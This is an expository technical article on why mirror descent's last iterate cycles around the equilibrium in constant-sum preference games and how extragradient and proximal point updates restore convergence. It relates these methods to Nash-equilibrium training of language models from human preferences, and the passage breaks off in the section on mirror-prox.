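# Last-iterate convergence in constant-sum games: mirror descent, extragradient updates and preference-based training of language models

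## What are constant-sum games, and what does it mean for the last iterate to converge?

A constant-sum game is a two-player game in which the payoffs always add up to the same number, so whatever one player gains the other loses. Chess, two-player poker and rock-paper-scissors are examples. Learning algorithms for these games usually have two copies of a learner play each other over many rounds, with each copy shifting its strategy towards the actions that did well. The strategy a learner holds after a given round is called an iterate, and the one it holds when training stops is the last iterate. With mirror descent, the standard method, the average of all the iterates is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium of the game, but the last iterate is not. Extragradient methods, which take a trial step before each real one, are the classical way to make the last iterate converge as well.

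The distinction mattered little when strategies were tables of numbers, which are easy to average. Neural networks are harder to average, so the distinction matters a good deal for them, especially for language models. Researchers now also train language models as players in a game whose payoffs are human preferences, and someone has to deploy a single model when training ends.

### Mixed strategies and equilibrium

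Let a matrix A hold the first player's payoff for every pair of actions. The second player receives a fixed total minus that payoff. Subtracting half of the total from each player's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's incentives, so theorems about zero-sum games also apply to constant-sum games.

A player who always makes the same choice in rock-paper-scissors is easy to beat, which is why players randomize. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. Machine-learning researchers call the same object a policy and write it π. When the players use π₁ and π₂, the first player's expected payoff is V(π₁, π₂) = π₁ᵀAπ₂. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

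max over π₁ of (min over π₂ of V(π₁, π₂)) = min over π₂ of (max over π₁ of V(π₁, π₂)).

On the left, the first player commits to a policy and the opponent picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the second player commits first. By the minimax theorem, the order doesn't matter as long as both players may randomize, and both sides equal the value of the game. A pair of policies that secures this value for both players is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by deviating alone. At least one equilibrium always exists, but there may be others, as Wibisono, Tao and Piliouras (2022) note in *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games*.

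### The preference game

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) defines the relevant game for language models. Two players each submit a response to the same prompt. The first player's payoff is P(y, y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first player's response y to the second player's response y′. The second player's payoff is P(y′, y) = 1 − P(y, y′), so the two payoffs always sum to 1. In matrix form, every entry of P + Pᵀ is 1. Each prompt defines a separate game, but theorists usually omit the prompt from the notation. The main reason to use a game instead of a quality score for each response is that a group's preferences can be cyclic, which no such score can represent.

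This game has a symmetry that most constant-sum games lack. For any policy π, the number πᵀPπ equals its transpose πᵀPᵀπ, and the two add up to 1, so a policy that plays against a copy of itself earns exactly 1/2. Since an opponent can always copy, no policy guarantees more than 1/2, and the minimax theorem then puts the value at 1/2. An equilibrium policy is therefore one that wins at least half the time against every other policy. If π₁ has that property, the pair (π₁, π₁) is also an equilibrium. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same game from social choice theory, calls its solution a Minimax Winner, and proves as a lemma that such a symmetric equilibrium always exists. The equilibrium is not always unique, although *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) states that it is.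 If two responses tie with each other and beat everything else, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium.

Rock-paper-scissors is a preference game with three responses. Each entry below is the probability that the row beats the column.

| | rock | paper | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| paper | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| scissors | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Against a policy that plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (r, p, s), rock earns 1/2 + (s − p)/2, paper earns 1/2 + (r − s)/2, and scissors earns 1/2 + (p − r)/2. At equilibrium no response may earn more than 1/2, which requires s ≤ p ≤ r ≤ s. So the uniform policy (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is the only equilibrium policy, and every response earns 1/2 against it. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if both equilibrium policies put positive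 probability on every action, all actions earn the same against them.

Rational people can produce such a cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and three equally large groups. Each group is indifferent between the responses except on a single pair: the first group prefers the second response to the first, the second prefers the first to the third, and the third prefers the third to the second. No group is inconsistent, but in the pooled population each response beats one of the other two with probability 2/3 and loses to the other with the same probability. This is rock-paper-scissors with smaller margins, and its equilibrium is again uniform.

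Computing an equilibrium by repeated play generally takes two learners, which for large models means keeping two models in memory. Swamy and colleagues show by induction that the preference game needs only one, because it is symmetric. If both players start at the same policy π, the first player's payoffs are the entries of Pπ, and because P plus its transpose is 1 in every entry, the second player's payoffs are the same. Identical learners with the same feedback make the same update, so their policies still match after each round and the second copy is redundant. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that the opponent in self-play becomes part of the environment, so ordinary single-agent methods apply. It also notes that self-play can oscillate outside games of perfect information such as chess. Rock-paper-scissors is not a game of perfect information, because each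 player moves without seeing the other's choice.

### Measuring the distance to equilibrium

The policy π = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) plays rock too often. By the formulas above, rock has a payoff of 0.45 against it, paper 0.65 and scissors 0.40. An opponent who knows the policy plays paper every time and wins 65% of the games.

The duality gap turns this into a number. It is the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to their best responses:

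gap(π₁, π₂) = max over π′ of V(π′, π₂) − min over π″ of V(π₁, π″).

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium. When both players use π in a preference game, each can gain up to the best available payoff minus 1/2 by switching strategies, so the gap is twice that difference. For π = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the gap is 2 × (0.65 − 0.50) = 0.30.

Two other measures compare the policy directly with an equilibrium policy π*, without asking what anyone could win. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, TV(π*, π) = ½ Σ |π*(y) − π(y)|. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

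KL(π*, π) = Σ π*(y) log(π*(y)/π(y)).

The KL divergence is not symmetric, and it becomes infinite if π gives zero probability to a response that π* uses. For the policy above and the uniform equilibrium, the total variation distance is 0.167 and the KL divergence is 0.070 (with natural logarithms).

Lazarsfeld and colleagues put the measures in order. With a the largest absolute entry of the payoff matrix, and with TV and KL each summed over the two players,

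gap² / (2a)² ≤ TV² ≤ KL.

The left half holds because moving probability changes an opponent's best payoff at most in proportion to the amount moved and the size of the payoffs. The right half follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on total variation by KL divergence. In a preference game, subtracting 1/2 from every payoff leaves the gap unchanged and reduces a to at most 1/2, so the inequality becomes gap² ≤ TV² ≤ KL. In the example, the values are 0.09 ≤ 0.11 ≤ 0.14.

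So an algorithm that drives the KL divergence to zero also drives the gap to zero. The reverse does not hold in general. The cycle with margins of 2/3 has the same equilibrium as rock-paper-scissors, so the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has the same total variation and KL divergence from equilibrium in both games, but its gap is 0.10 instead of 0.30. If people preferred each winner only 51% of the time, the gap would be 0.006. Even a policy that plays rock 98% of the time, and the others 1% each, would then have a gap of about 0.02, while its KL divergence from equilibrium is almost 2. A small gap means that nobody can exploit the policy by much, but the policy may still be far from the equilibrium. A convergence result stated in one measure can therefore be much weaker than a similar-looking result in another.

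### The mirror descent update

Gradient ascent on a policy runs into an immediate difficulty, because a step in the direction of higher payoff may produce negative probabilities or probabilities that do not add up to 1. Mirror descent handles this by choosing the next policy from among valid policies only, with a penalty for moving far from the current one. The penalty is a Bregman divergence. Given a strictly convex function φ, it is

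D(π, π′) = φ(π) − φ(π′) − ⟨∇φ(π′), π − π′⟩,

the amount by which φ at π exceeds the straight-line prediction made from π′. Wibisono and colleagues give the two standard cases: half the squared length produces half the squared Euclidean distance, and negative entropy, Σ π(y) log π(y), produces the KL divergence.

With the KL divergence and step size η, the update for a learner playing itself in a preference game is

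πₜ₊₁ = the policy π that maximizes η Σ π(y)(Pπₜ)(y) − KL(π, πₜ),

where (Pπₜ)(y) is the payoff of response y against the current policy. To solve it, differentiate with respect to π(y) and add a multiplier λ for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1:

η(Pπₜ)(y) − log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − 1 − λ = 0.

The terms that do not depend on y only set the normalization, which leaves

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(η(Pπₜ)(y)).

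This is the multiplicative weights update (MWU), also known as Hedge. It multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with the response's payoff, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. From (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with η = 1, the factors are exp(0.45), exp(0.65) and exp(0.40), and the next policy is about (0.473, 0.347, 0.180). The probability of scissors falls even though the policy is shifting towards paper, which scissors beats.

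Neural networks for discrete choices do not output probabilities directly. They output a real number θ(y) for each option, a logit, and the softmax function π(y) = exp(θ(y)) / Σ exp(θ(y′)) converts logits into probabilities. Taking logarithms of the MWU formula gives

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηPπₜ.

Multiplicative weights is additive in logits, with each response's logit accumulating that response's payoffs. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the policy unchanged, so using payoffs from −1 to 1, as Swamy and colleagues do, instead of from 0 to 1 only changes the step size by a factor of two.

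### Which iterate converges

An algorithm that runs for T rounds produces policies π₁, …, π_T (subscripts now count rounds), and a theorem that it "converges" may refer to any of several things. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games*, state the definitions for individual iterates in terms of the duality gap:

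- Last-iterate convergence: the gap of π_T goes to zero as T grows.
- Random-iterate convergence: the mean of the gaps of π₁, …, π_T goes to zero, so a policy drawn at random from the run is probably good.
- Best-iterate convergence: the smallest gap among π₁, …, π_T goes to zero.

If a bound on the last iterate holds at every T, a comparable bound holds for the best iterate. Cai and colleagues prove that the last and best iterates of the same algorithm can converge at very different speeds.

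Average-iterate convergence instead concerns the gap of the mixture π̄ = (π₁ + … + π_T)/T, a policy that the learner may never have held. In the preference game, regret bounds this gap. Define the regret, Reg(T), as the total payoff that the best fixed policy would have earned against π₁, …, π_T, minus what the learner earned. The learner played itself, so it earned exactly 1/2 per round. Because payoffs are linear, the best fixed policy would have earned T times its payoff against π̄. No policy therefore earns more than 1/2 + Reg(T)/T against π̄, and the gap of π̄ is at most 2·Reg(T)/T. Mirror descent with well-chosen step sizes has regret per round of order 1/√T, as Munos and colleagues recall, so the gap of the average shrinks at that rate.

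The argument does not apply to the individual policies. A learner could play pure rock in the first round, pure paper in the second and pure scissors in the third, then repeat the cycle. After any multiple of three rounds, the average is exactly the equilibrium. But each policy loses every game to the right reply and has a gap of 1, the largest possible, so the last, the random and the best iterate all fail to approach the equilibrium. Mirror descent changes its policy more smoothly, but its policies also circle the equilibrium.

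Swamy and colleagues show the same thing in practice. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with a judge whose preferences were cyclic. Between two runs, the judge preferred the one that ended in the sector of the plane just ahead of the other, and if both ended in the same sector, it preferred the one that ended farther from the centre. The ideal policy spreads its endpoints evenly around the circle. During training, the robot's endpoints swept out full circles, which matches the ideal on average. A copy saved at one moment would presumably have favoured one part of the circle and lost to runs that ended just ahead.

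### Why the last iterate matters for neural networks

If the average policy is what converges, the obvious choice is to deploy it. This is easy when policies are stored as tables of probabilities. For neural networks, the natural shortcut is to average the weights, but this does not average the policies, even in the simplest case, where the parameters are the logits themselves. For example, an equal mixture of the rock-paper-scissors policies (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) plays scissors 1% of the time. Averaging their logits gives about (0.476, 0.476, 0.048), which plays scissors nearly five times as often, because averaging logits gives the normalized geometric mean of the probabilities. In a deep network, the logits are a complicated function of the weights, so averaging the weights need not give even the geometric mean.

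Munos and colleagues tried a version of the shortcut, a moving average of past parameters, which they describe as a first-order approximation to the mixture of past policies. In their summarization experiment, with a large language model as judge, the averaged policy won 48% of comparisons against the last iterate of the same run at one averaging rate and 66% at a slower rate. Averaging parameters may still be useful, but the theorem about π̄ does not apply to it.

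A system can reproduce π̄ exactly by keeping every past model and drawing one at random to write each response in full. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, call averaging over all past language models prohibitive in both storage and computation. Drawing one model per response avoids most of the extra computation, but every model must still be stored and ready to serve. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, so a thousand iterates take up 14 terabytes.

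Methods with only an average-iterate guarantee tend to skip the averaging in practice. The theoretical algorithm of Swamy and colleagues returns the mixture of all policies, but their practical version returns the checkpoint that did best on validation data. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) also proves convergence for the equal mixture of all T policies. Best-iterate convergence would justify picking a single checkpoint only if it were chosen by its duality gap. Measuring that gap requires finding a best response to the language model, which takes roughly another training run.

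Researchers on poker and similar games had already worked around this problem by training a second network to imitate the average strategy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes an agent with one network that learns a best response to the current opponents and another that learns, by supervised classification, to copy the agent's own past best responses. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) does the same for a regret-minimizing algorithm widely used in poker, explaining that the average strategy is the one that converges. To imitate the average, the method keeps a separate buffer of strategies from across the iterations, as *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) explains.

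Imitation adds error because the second network only approximates its training data. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) stores the past networks instead and reports much better play. *DREAM* (2020) confirms that drawing one stored network for a whole game is mathematically equivalent to playing the average, and describes the extra disk space as minor. This is compatible with the judgement by Zhou and colleagues because the networks differ enormously in size. With language models, one could in principle save responses from every stage of training and fine-tune a final model on the pooled set. This would require another training run, and the imitation error would add to any gap the average still had.

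## Why do the final strategies fail to converge when both players use mirror descent?

A single line of algebra shows why mirror descent's guarantee covers the average policy but not the last one. Write the multiplicative weights update with its normalizing constant Zₜ:

πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) · exp(η(Pπₜ)(y)) / Zₜ, where Zₜ = Σ πₜ(y) exp(η(Pπₜ)(y)).

Pick any fixed policy p and ask how its KL divergence from the learner's policy changes in one step. Taking logarithms and averaging over p gives

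KL(p, πₜ₊₁) − KL(p, πₜ) = log Zₜ − η pᵀPπₜ.

The last term is η times the payoff that p would have earned in round t. An upper bound on log Zₜ leads to the guarantee for the average policy, while a lower bound on it shows that the last iterate moves away from the equilibrium.

### What the average policy achieves

A learner playing a copy of itself earns 1/2 on average, and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on averages of exponentials, then gives log Zₜ ≤ η/2 + η²/8. Substituting this into the identity and rearranging,

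pᵀPπₜ − 1/2 ≤ [KL(p, πₜ) − KL(p, πₜ₊₁)]/η + η/8.

The left side is the regret against p in round t. Over T rounds the divergences cancel in pairs, so only the first and the last remain, and the last is never negative. If the learner starts from the uniform policy over n responses, the first is at most log n, so

Reg(T) ≤ (log n)/η + ηT/8.

The best step size is η = √(8 log n / T), which makes the regret at most √(T log n / 2). Since the duality gap of the average policy is at most 2·Reg(T)/T, it is at most √(2 log n / T). With three responses, this bound is 0.015 after 10,000 rounds, and making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. The number of responses matters much less, since going from three to a thousand raises the bound by a factor of 2.5.

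Freund and Schapire's *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996) proves a similar bound with slightly different constants. The learner's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed strategy by at most √(2 log n / T) + (log n)/T against any opponent, even one who sees the learner's mixed strategy before choosing. By letting the opponent play a best response in every round, Freund and Schapire also obtained a short new proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem, in which the average strategies approximately solve the game. Their later journal article, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), bases its analysis on the KL divergence, as the derivation above does.

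The step size in this result depends on T, so the learner has to know in advance how long it will play, or shrink its steps as it goes. With a fixed η, the same calculation bounds the gap of the average by 2(log n)/(ηT) + η/4, and the second term does not shrink as T grows.

### Why each step moves away from a mixed equilibrium

Now let p be an equilibrium policy π* that gives positive probability to every response, which game theorists call an interior equilibrium. Every response earns exactly 1/2 against π*, so the learner's policy does too, and π* therefore earns 1/2 against the learner. The identity becomes

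KL(π*, πₜ₊₁) − KL(π*, πₜ) = log Zₜ − η/2.

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents. The average exponent here is η·πₜᵀPπₜ = η/2, so the change in divergence is never negative. It is zero only if every response has the same expected payoff against πₜ, which makes πₜ an equilibrium. From any other starting policy with full support, each step strictly increases the divergence, whatever the value of η.

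For the earlier rock-paper-scissors step from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with η = 1,

Z = 0.5·exp(0.45) + 0.3·exp(0.65) + 0.2·exp(0.40) ≈ 1.6572,

and log Z ≈ 0.5051. The KL divergence from the uniform equilibrium rises by 0.0051, from 0.0702 to 0.0754. To second order, the increase is η²/2 times the variance of the payoffs under the current policy. The variance here is 0.01, which predicts an increase of 0.0050.

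The duality gap, however, falls from 0.300 to 0.293 in this step, because an opponent who always plays paper gains slightly less against the new policy than against the old one. The gap goes up and down as the policy circles, so a practitioner who looked at only a few consecutive steps could mistake a temporary fall for convergence.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved the general theorem for two learners. The standard analysis gives an upper bound on the growth of the KL divergence, and they added a nonnegative lower bound. Their result extends to players with different step sizes and to other regularizers, including the one that produces gradient descent.

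### The same effect without probabilities

The probability simplex is not to blame, because the simplest unconstrained game has the same problem. One player chooses a real number x to minimize xy, and the other chooses y to maximize it. The equilibrium is (0, 0). If both take a gradient step at the same time,

x′ = x − ηy, y′ = y + ηx,

then the cross terms cancel and x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²). Every step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + η². At η = 0.1 the squared distance grows by 1% per step and is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps.

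The step direction, (−y, x), is perpendicular to the line from the equilibrium to the current point. The step is therefore tangent to the circle centered at the equilibrium and ends outside it, farther from the equilibrium. Each player's move would improve its payoff if the opponent stayed still, but the opponent moves at the same time and cancels the gain.

### Cycles in continuous time

As the step size goes to zero, the tangent steps approach motion along the circle itself. Likewise, if the logits in the preference game change at the rate Pπ, the KL divergence from an interior equilibrium stays constant, because its rate of change is πᵀPπ − π*ᵀPπ = 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. In rock-paper-scissors, a constant divergence from the uniform policy means a constant product of the three probabilities. From (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the policy follows the closed curve on which the product is 0.03. The discrete step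 above reduced the product to about 0.0295, which puts the policy on a slightly larger curve.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, proved that this failure to converge is typical of two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium when both players use follow-the-regularized-leader. Learners in this family play the policy that maximizes past payoff minus a convex penalty. With negative entropy as the penalty, the learner is the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. Almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, which is called Poincaré recurrence.

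To prove this, they first describe each player by the differences between its accumulated payoffs and show that the motion preserves volume in that space, so a set of starting points can never shrink to a single point. They then show that a quantity closely related to the Bregman divergence from equilibrium stays constant, which keeps the trajectories bounded. By a theorem Poincaré proved in 1890, bounded motion that preserves volume must keep returning close to where it started. The result also holds when the two players use different penalties.

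In continuous time, these learners have average regret of order 1/t, which shrinks much faster than the discrete algorithm's 1/√T. Their average policies therefore approach equilibrium quickly, but the policies themselves never converge.

### Do smaller steps help?

With smaller steps, the strategies follow the closed curve more closely but still move outward. In rock-paper-scissors, each update near the uniform policy rotates the logits by about η/√12 radians, so a full circuit takes about 22/η steps. Each update also multiplies the KL divergence by about 1 + η²/12.

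| step size η | steps per circuit | KL divergence after one circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 6.0 times as large |
| 0.1 | 218 | 1.20 times as large |
| 0.01 | 2,177 | 1.02 times as large |

A step size of 0.01 makes the spiral hard to see in a short run. But the policy keeps circling, so the final policy depends on when training stops.

Shrinking the step size over time does not fix this either. Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues (2018) prove in *Optimistic Mirror Descent in Saddle-Point Problems* that in matrix games with an interior equilibrium, the Bregman divergence from the equilibrium never decreases under mirror descent with exact gradients, even when the step size varies. A learner that starts away from equilibrium therefore cannot converge to it under any schedule. Hoeffding's lemma does limit the drift, since it implies that the divergence rises by at most η²/8 in a step of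 size η. With a step size of 1/t in round t, the total increase over an infinite run is at most π²/48 (here π is the number), or about 0.21. The learner then stays away from the boundary and keeps circling the equilibrium more and more slowly.

The step size that is best for the average policy does not make the last policy converge. With η = √(8 log 3 / T), the KL divergence from equilibrium near the centre grows over the whole run by a factor of about exp(Tη²/12) = 3^(2/3), or 2.1. Because T cancels, the last policy still ends up about twice as far from equilibrium, in KL divergence, as it began, even when a longer run with correspondingly smaller steps brings the average policy arbitrarily close.

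### Where the spiral ends

With a fixed step size, the policy eventually approaches the boundary of the simplex, where at least one probability is zero. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) proves this by contradiction for any fixed step size up to 1/4, with payoffs between −1 and 1. If the divergence from an interior equilibrium stayed below some bound, the policies would remain in a closed region away from both the boundary and the equilibria. The variance of the payoffs in that region is above some positive minimum, so the divergence would grow by at least a fixed amount in every step and eventually exceed the bound. The divergence must therefore grow without limit, which can happen only if some probability goes towards zero. Cheung stresses that the errors accumulate towards the boundary even when the step is arbitrarily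 small.

In rock-paper-scissors, this also keeps the duality gap large. Among policies that never play scissors, the one that plays rock 1/3 of the time and paper 2/3 has the smallest gap, 1/3. Paper and scissors each have a win rate of 2/3 against it. By symmetry, no policy on the boundary has a smaller gap. A learner that starts at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with a gap of 0.30, therefore ends up permanently near policies that are easier to exploit than its starting policy.

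It does not settle at one point of the boundary, though. For two-player games with a unique interior equilibrium and small enough steps, Cheung shows that at least two of the probabilities keep falling below every positive threshold and then recovering above a fixed level. A response that has almost vanished does well again once the response it beats is common, but its probability takes a long time to recover because it grows multiplicatively from a tiny value.

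*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2020) follows a cloud of starting points for a pair of learners instead of a single trajectory. If the game meets a mild regularity condition, the cloud's volume in the space of accumulated payoffs grows exponentially as long as the corresponding policies stay away from the boundary. Small differences between starting points grow too, which makes the system Lyapunov chaotic, so a rounding error in a simulation can change where the run ends up. The expansion also means that no region in the interior can contain the learners indefinitely. The paper also shows that, under a further condition, every starting point has others arbitrarily close to it from which each player comes to put nearly all its probability on a single action, even if the only equilibrium is fully mixed.

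Learners that start at the equilibrium stay there if they receive exact expected payoffs. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) studies learners that instead sample an action in each round and update on the payoffs against the opponent's sampled action. With a fixed step size, these learners move away from the equilibrium even if they start there, and in the long run they spend almost all their time playing nearly pure strategies.

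The average strategies can still converge when the final ones do not. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) analyses fixed-step gradient descent in games with two players, two actions each and a unique fully mixed equilibrium. From some round onward, at least one player is always playing a pure strategy, but regret over T rounds grows only like √T and the average strategies converge to the exact equilibrium. Each circuit around the equilibrium lies farther out than the last by about a constant distance, and the number of rounds it takes is proportional to its distance from the equilibrium. T rounds therefore contain about √T circuits, each of which adds a bounded amount of regret. The argument relies heavily on the geometry of these small games. For larger games, the general fixed-step bound still leaves an error proportional to the step size η.

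### Taking turns

A cheap change is to let the players move alternately. In the game xy, the second player then responds to the first player's new choice:

x′ = x − ηy, y′ = y + ηx′.

This small difference stops the outward spiral. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays the same from round to round, and for η below 2 its level curves are ellipses. The players' strategies therefore keep moving around one ellipse without converging to the equilibrium.

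Wibisono and colleagues extend the analysis to mirror descent on constrained sets such as the probability simplex. The modified energy is not exactly constant there, but they bound its growth under a smoothness assumption. This gives average regret of order K^(−2/3) after K rounds, compared with K^(−1/2) for the usual bound on simultaneous updates. Alternating the updates therefore improves the guarantee for the average policy but still gives none for the last one.

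Alternating updates are attractive for large models because they save memory. As Wibisono and colleagues point out, they need no copies of intermediate variables. Part of this advantage is lost in a preference game, because once the second learner responds to the first's new policy, the two policies differ and training can no longer use a single model.

### When mirror descent does converge

Everything so far depends on an equilibrium that mixes over all responses. For any equilibrium policy π*, interior or not, the identity at the start of the section can be split into two parts:

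KL(π*, πₜ₊₁) − KL(π*, πₜ) = (log Zₜ − η/2) − η(π*ᵀPπₜ − 1/2).

The first bracketed term is the outward drift, which is of order η². The second is the margin by which the equilibrium policy beats the current one. This margin is zero when the equilibrium is interior. When it is positive, it moves the policy toward the equilibrium in proportion to η, which can outweigh the drift if η is small.

Suppose one response, c, beats every other with probability at least 1/2 + m, for some m > 0. Social choice theorists call c a Condorcet winner. The only equilibrium policy is to play c every time, and the KL divergence from it is simply −log πₜ(c). Two estimates are enough:

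- Against the current policy, c wins with probability at least 1/2 + m(1 − πₜ(c)).
- The variance of the payoffs is at most 1 − πₜ(c), since payoffs can differ from that of c only when the policy plays something else. For η up to 1, this keeps the outward drift below η²(1 − πₜ(c)).

Together they show that if η is smaller than m, the divergence falls by at least η(m − η)(1 − πₜ(c)) per step until πₜ(c) reaches 1, so the last iterate converges. Convergence is eventually linear, because once c dominates, the probability of another response y shrinks by a factor of about exp(−η(P(c, y) − 1/2)) per step. If c is preferred to y 60% of the time and η = 0.05, that probability falls by about 0.5% per step, or by a factor of ten about every 460 steps.

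In games between these two extremes, the equilibria use only some of the responses. If rock-paper-scissors has a fourth response that loses to the other three, the fourth disappears from the learner's policy while the probabilities of the other three keep cycling. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras prove in continuous time that the players drop every action that no equilibrium uses and keep shifting among the rest forever, unless the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure. Mirror descent with small steps therefore converges when a population's preferences contain a clear winner, however many cycles there are among the losing responses, but it fails to converge when the best responses form a cycle.

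Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues prove convergence for a wider class of games, which they call strictly coherent. In these games, the inward pull towards an equilibrium is positive everywhere except at the equilibria themselves. Mirror descent then converges if its step sizes shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. The class includes games with strictly convex-concave payoffs but excludes matrix games with an interior equilibrium, because their payoffs are linear in each player's policy and the pull is exactly zero. Penalizing each policy's distance from a reference can add the missing curvature, but it changes the game. Taking a trial step before each update makes the last iterate converge in the original game.

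## Why does an extragradient update make the last iterate converge?

Mirror descent spirals outward because each player responds to the opponent's current strategy while the opponent is already moving away from it. An extragradient update has both players look one step ahead by taking a trial step and computing the gradient at the resulting point. They then return to their starting strategies and apply that gradient from there.

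Write z for the two players' strategies together and F(z) for their gradients, with the sign reversed for the player who maximizes, so that both players move against F. The update from z to z′ is

ẑ = z − ηF(z),

z′ = z − ηF(ẑ).

The method uses the trial point ẑ only to compute a gradient. If the strategies are probabilities, it projects back onto the set of valid strategies after each step. Feng, Fu and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games* that G. M. Korpelevich introduced the method in 1976 with the same step size in both lines. Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020), in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate*, list Korpelevich's paper among those that prove last-iterate convergence in convex-concave games without giving a rate.

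### The game xy

In the game xy from the previous section, the step direction (−y, x) is perpendicular to the line from the equilibrium, and it turns as the players move around the centre. At the trial point (x − ηy, y + ηx) it has already turned a little:

(−y − ηx, x − ηy) = (−y, x) − η(x, y).

The first part is the old sideways direction. The second part points straight at the equilibrium, and the gradient at the starting point has no such component. Applying this direction from (x, y) gives

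x′ = x − ηy − η²x, y′ = y + ηx − η²y,

and therefore

x′² + y′² = ((1 − η²)² + η²)(x² + y²) = (1 − η² + η⁴)(x² + y²).

The sideways movement still adds η² to the factor, as it does when both players take plain gradient steps (gradient descent-ascent). But the inward component subtracts 2η² and adds back only η⁴. For small steps, the inward component therefore reduces the factor by about twice as much as the sideways movement increases it.

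Take η = 0.5 and start at (1, 0). A plain gradient step leads to (1, 0.5), where the squared distance from the origin is 1.25. The extragradient update instead steps from (1, 0) using the direction at (1, 0.5), which is (−0.5, 1). This leads to (0.75, 0.5), where the squared distance is 0.8125.

The correction works only if the trial step is short enough. The factor 1 − η² + η⁴ is smallest, at 0.75, when η is about 0.71. When η = 1, the factor is 1 again, and the players circle forever in quarter turns, moving from (1, 0) to (0, 1), then to (−1, 0), and so on. With larger steps they diverge.

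### The proximal point method

The benchmark for extragradient is an older method whose update uses the gradient at the point where the step lands:

z′ = z − ηF(z′).

This is the proximal point method. The update is implicit because z′ appears on both sides. In the game xy, solving the two equations gives x′ = (x − ηy)/(1 + η²) and y′ = (y + ηx)/(1 + η²), so each step divides the squared distance to the equilibrium (0, 0) by 1 + η². With η = 0.5, the players move from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.4). The step direction at (0.8, 0.4) is (−0.4, 0.8), and half of that is (−0.2, 0.4), the move they made.

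*A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2019) restates the general result, which goes back to Rockafellar (1976). For a game xᵀBy with an invertible matrix B and no constraints, each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by at most 1/(1 + η²λ), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of BᵀB. This holds for every positive η, so the method converges at any step size. However, each update requires solving the original game with an added penalty on how far each player moves, which can take as much computation as solving the original game.

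Extragradient approximates the solution of the implicit equation z′ = z − ηF(z′) with two evaluations of F. One way to solve this equation is to guess z′, substitute the guess into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. Starting from the guess z′ = z, the first substitution gives the trial point ẑ = z − ηF(z), which is where plain gradient descent-ascent stops. Substituting ẑ gives z − ηF(ẑ), the extragradient update.

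The factors for the game xy show how close the second substitution comes. As a power series,

1/(1 + η²) = 1 − η² + η⁴ − η⁶ + …,

and the extragradient factor consists of the first three terms. The difference is η⁶/(1 + η²), which is 0.0125 at η = 0.5 and about one millionth at η = 0.1. The same holds for any linear field F(z) = Az. The proximal point method multiplies z by the inverse of I + ηA, and Golowich and colleagues write the extragradient step as multiplication by I − ηA + (ηA)², the start of that inverse's series.

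| method | factor on the squared distance | factor at η = 0.5 | distance after 20 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient descent-ascent | 1 + η² | 1.25 | 9.3 |
| extragradient | 1 − η² + η⁴ | 0.8125 | 0.125 |
| proximal point | 1/(1 + η²) | 0.80 | 0.107 |

Twenty extragradient steps take 40 gradient evaluations. Spending the same 40 on plain gradient steps would leave the players at a distance of 87.

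### Mirror-prox and rock-paper-scissors

In 2004, Nemirovski, in *Prox-Method with Rate of Convergence O(1/T) for Variational Inequalities*, gave the method a form in which mirror descent steps replace the gradient steps. It is usually called mirror-prox. With the KL divergence, both steps are multiplicative weights updates. For a learner playing itself in a preference game, they are

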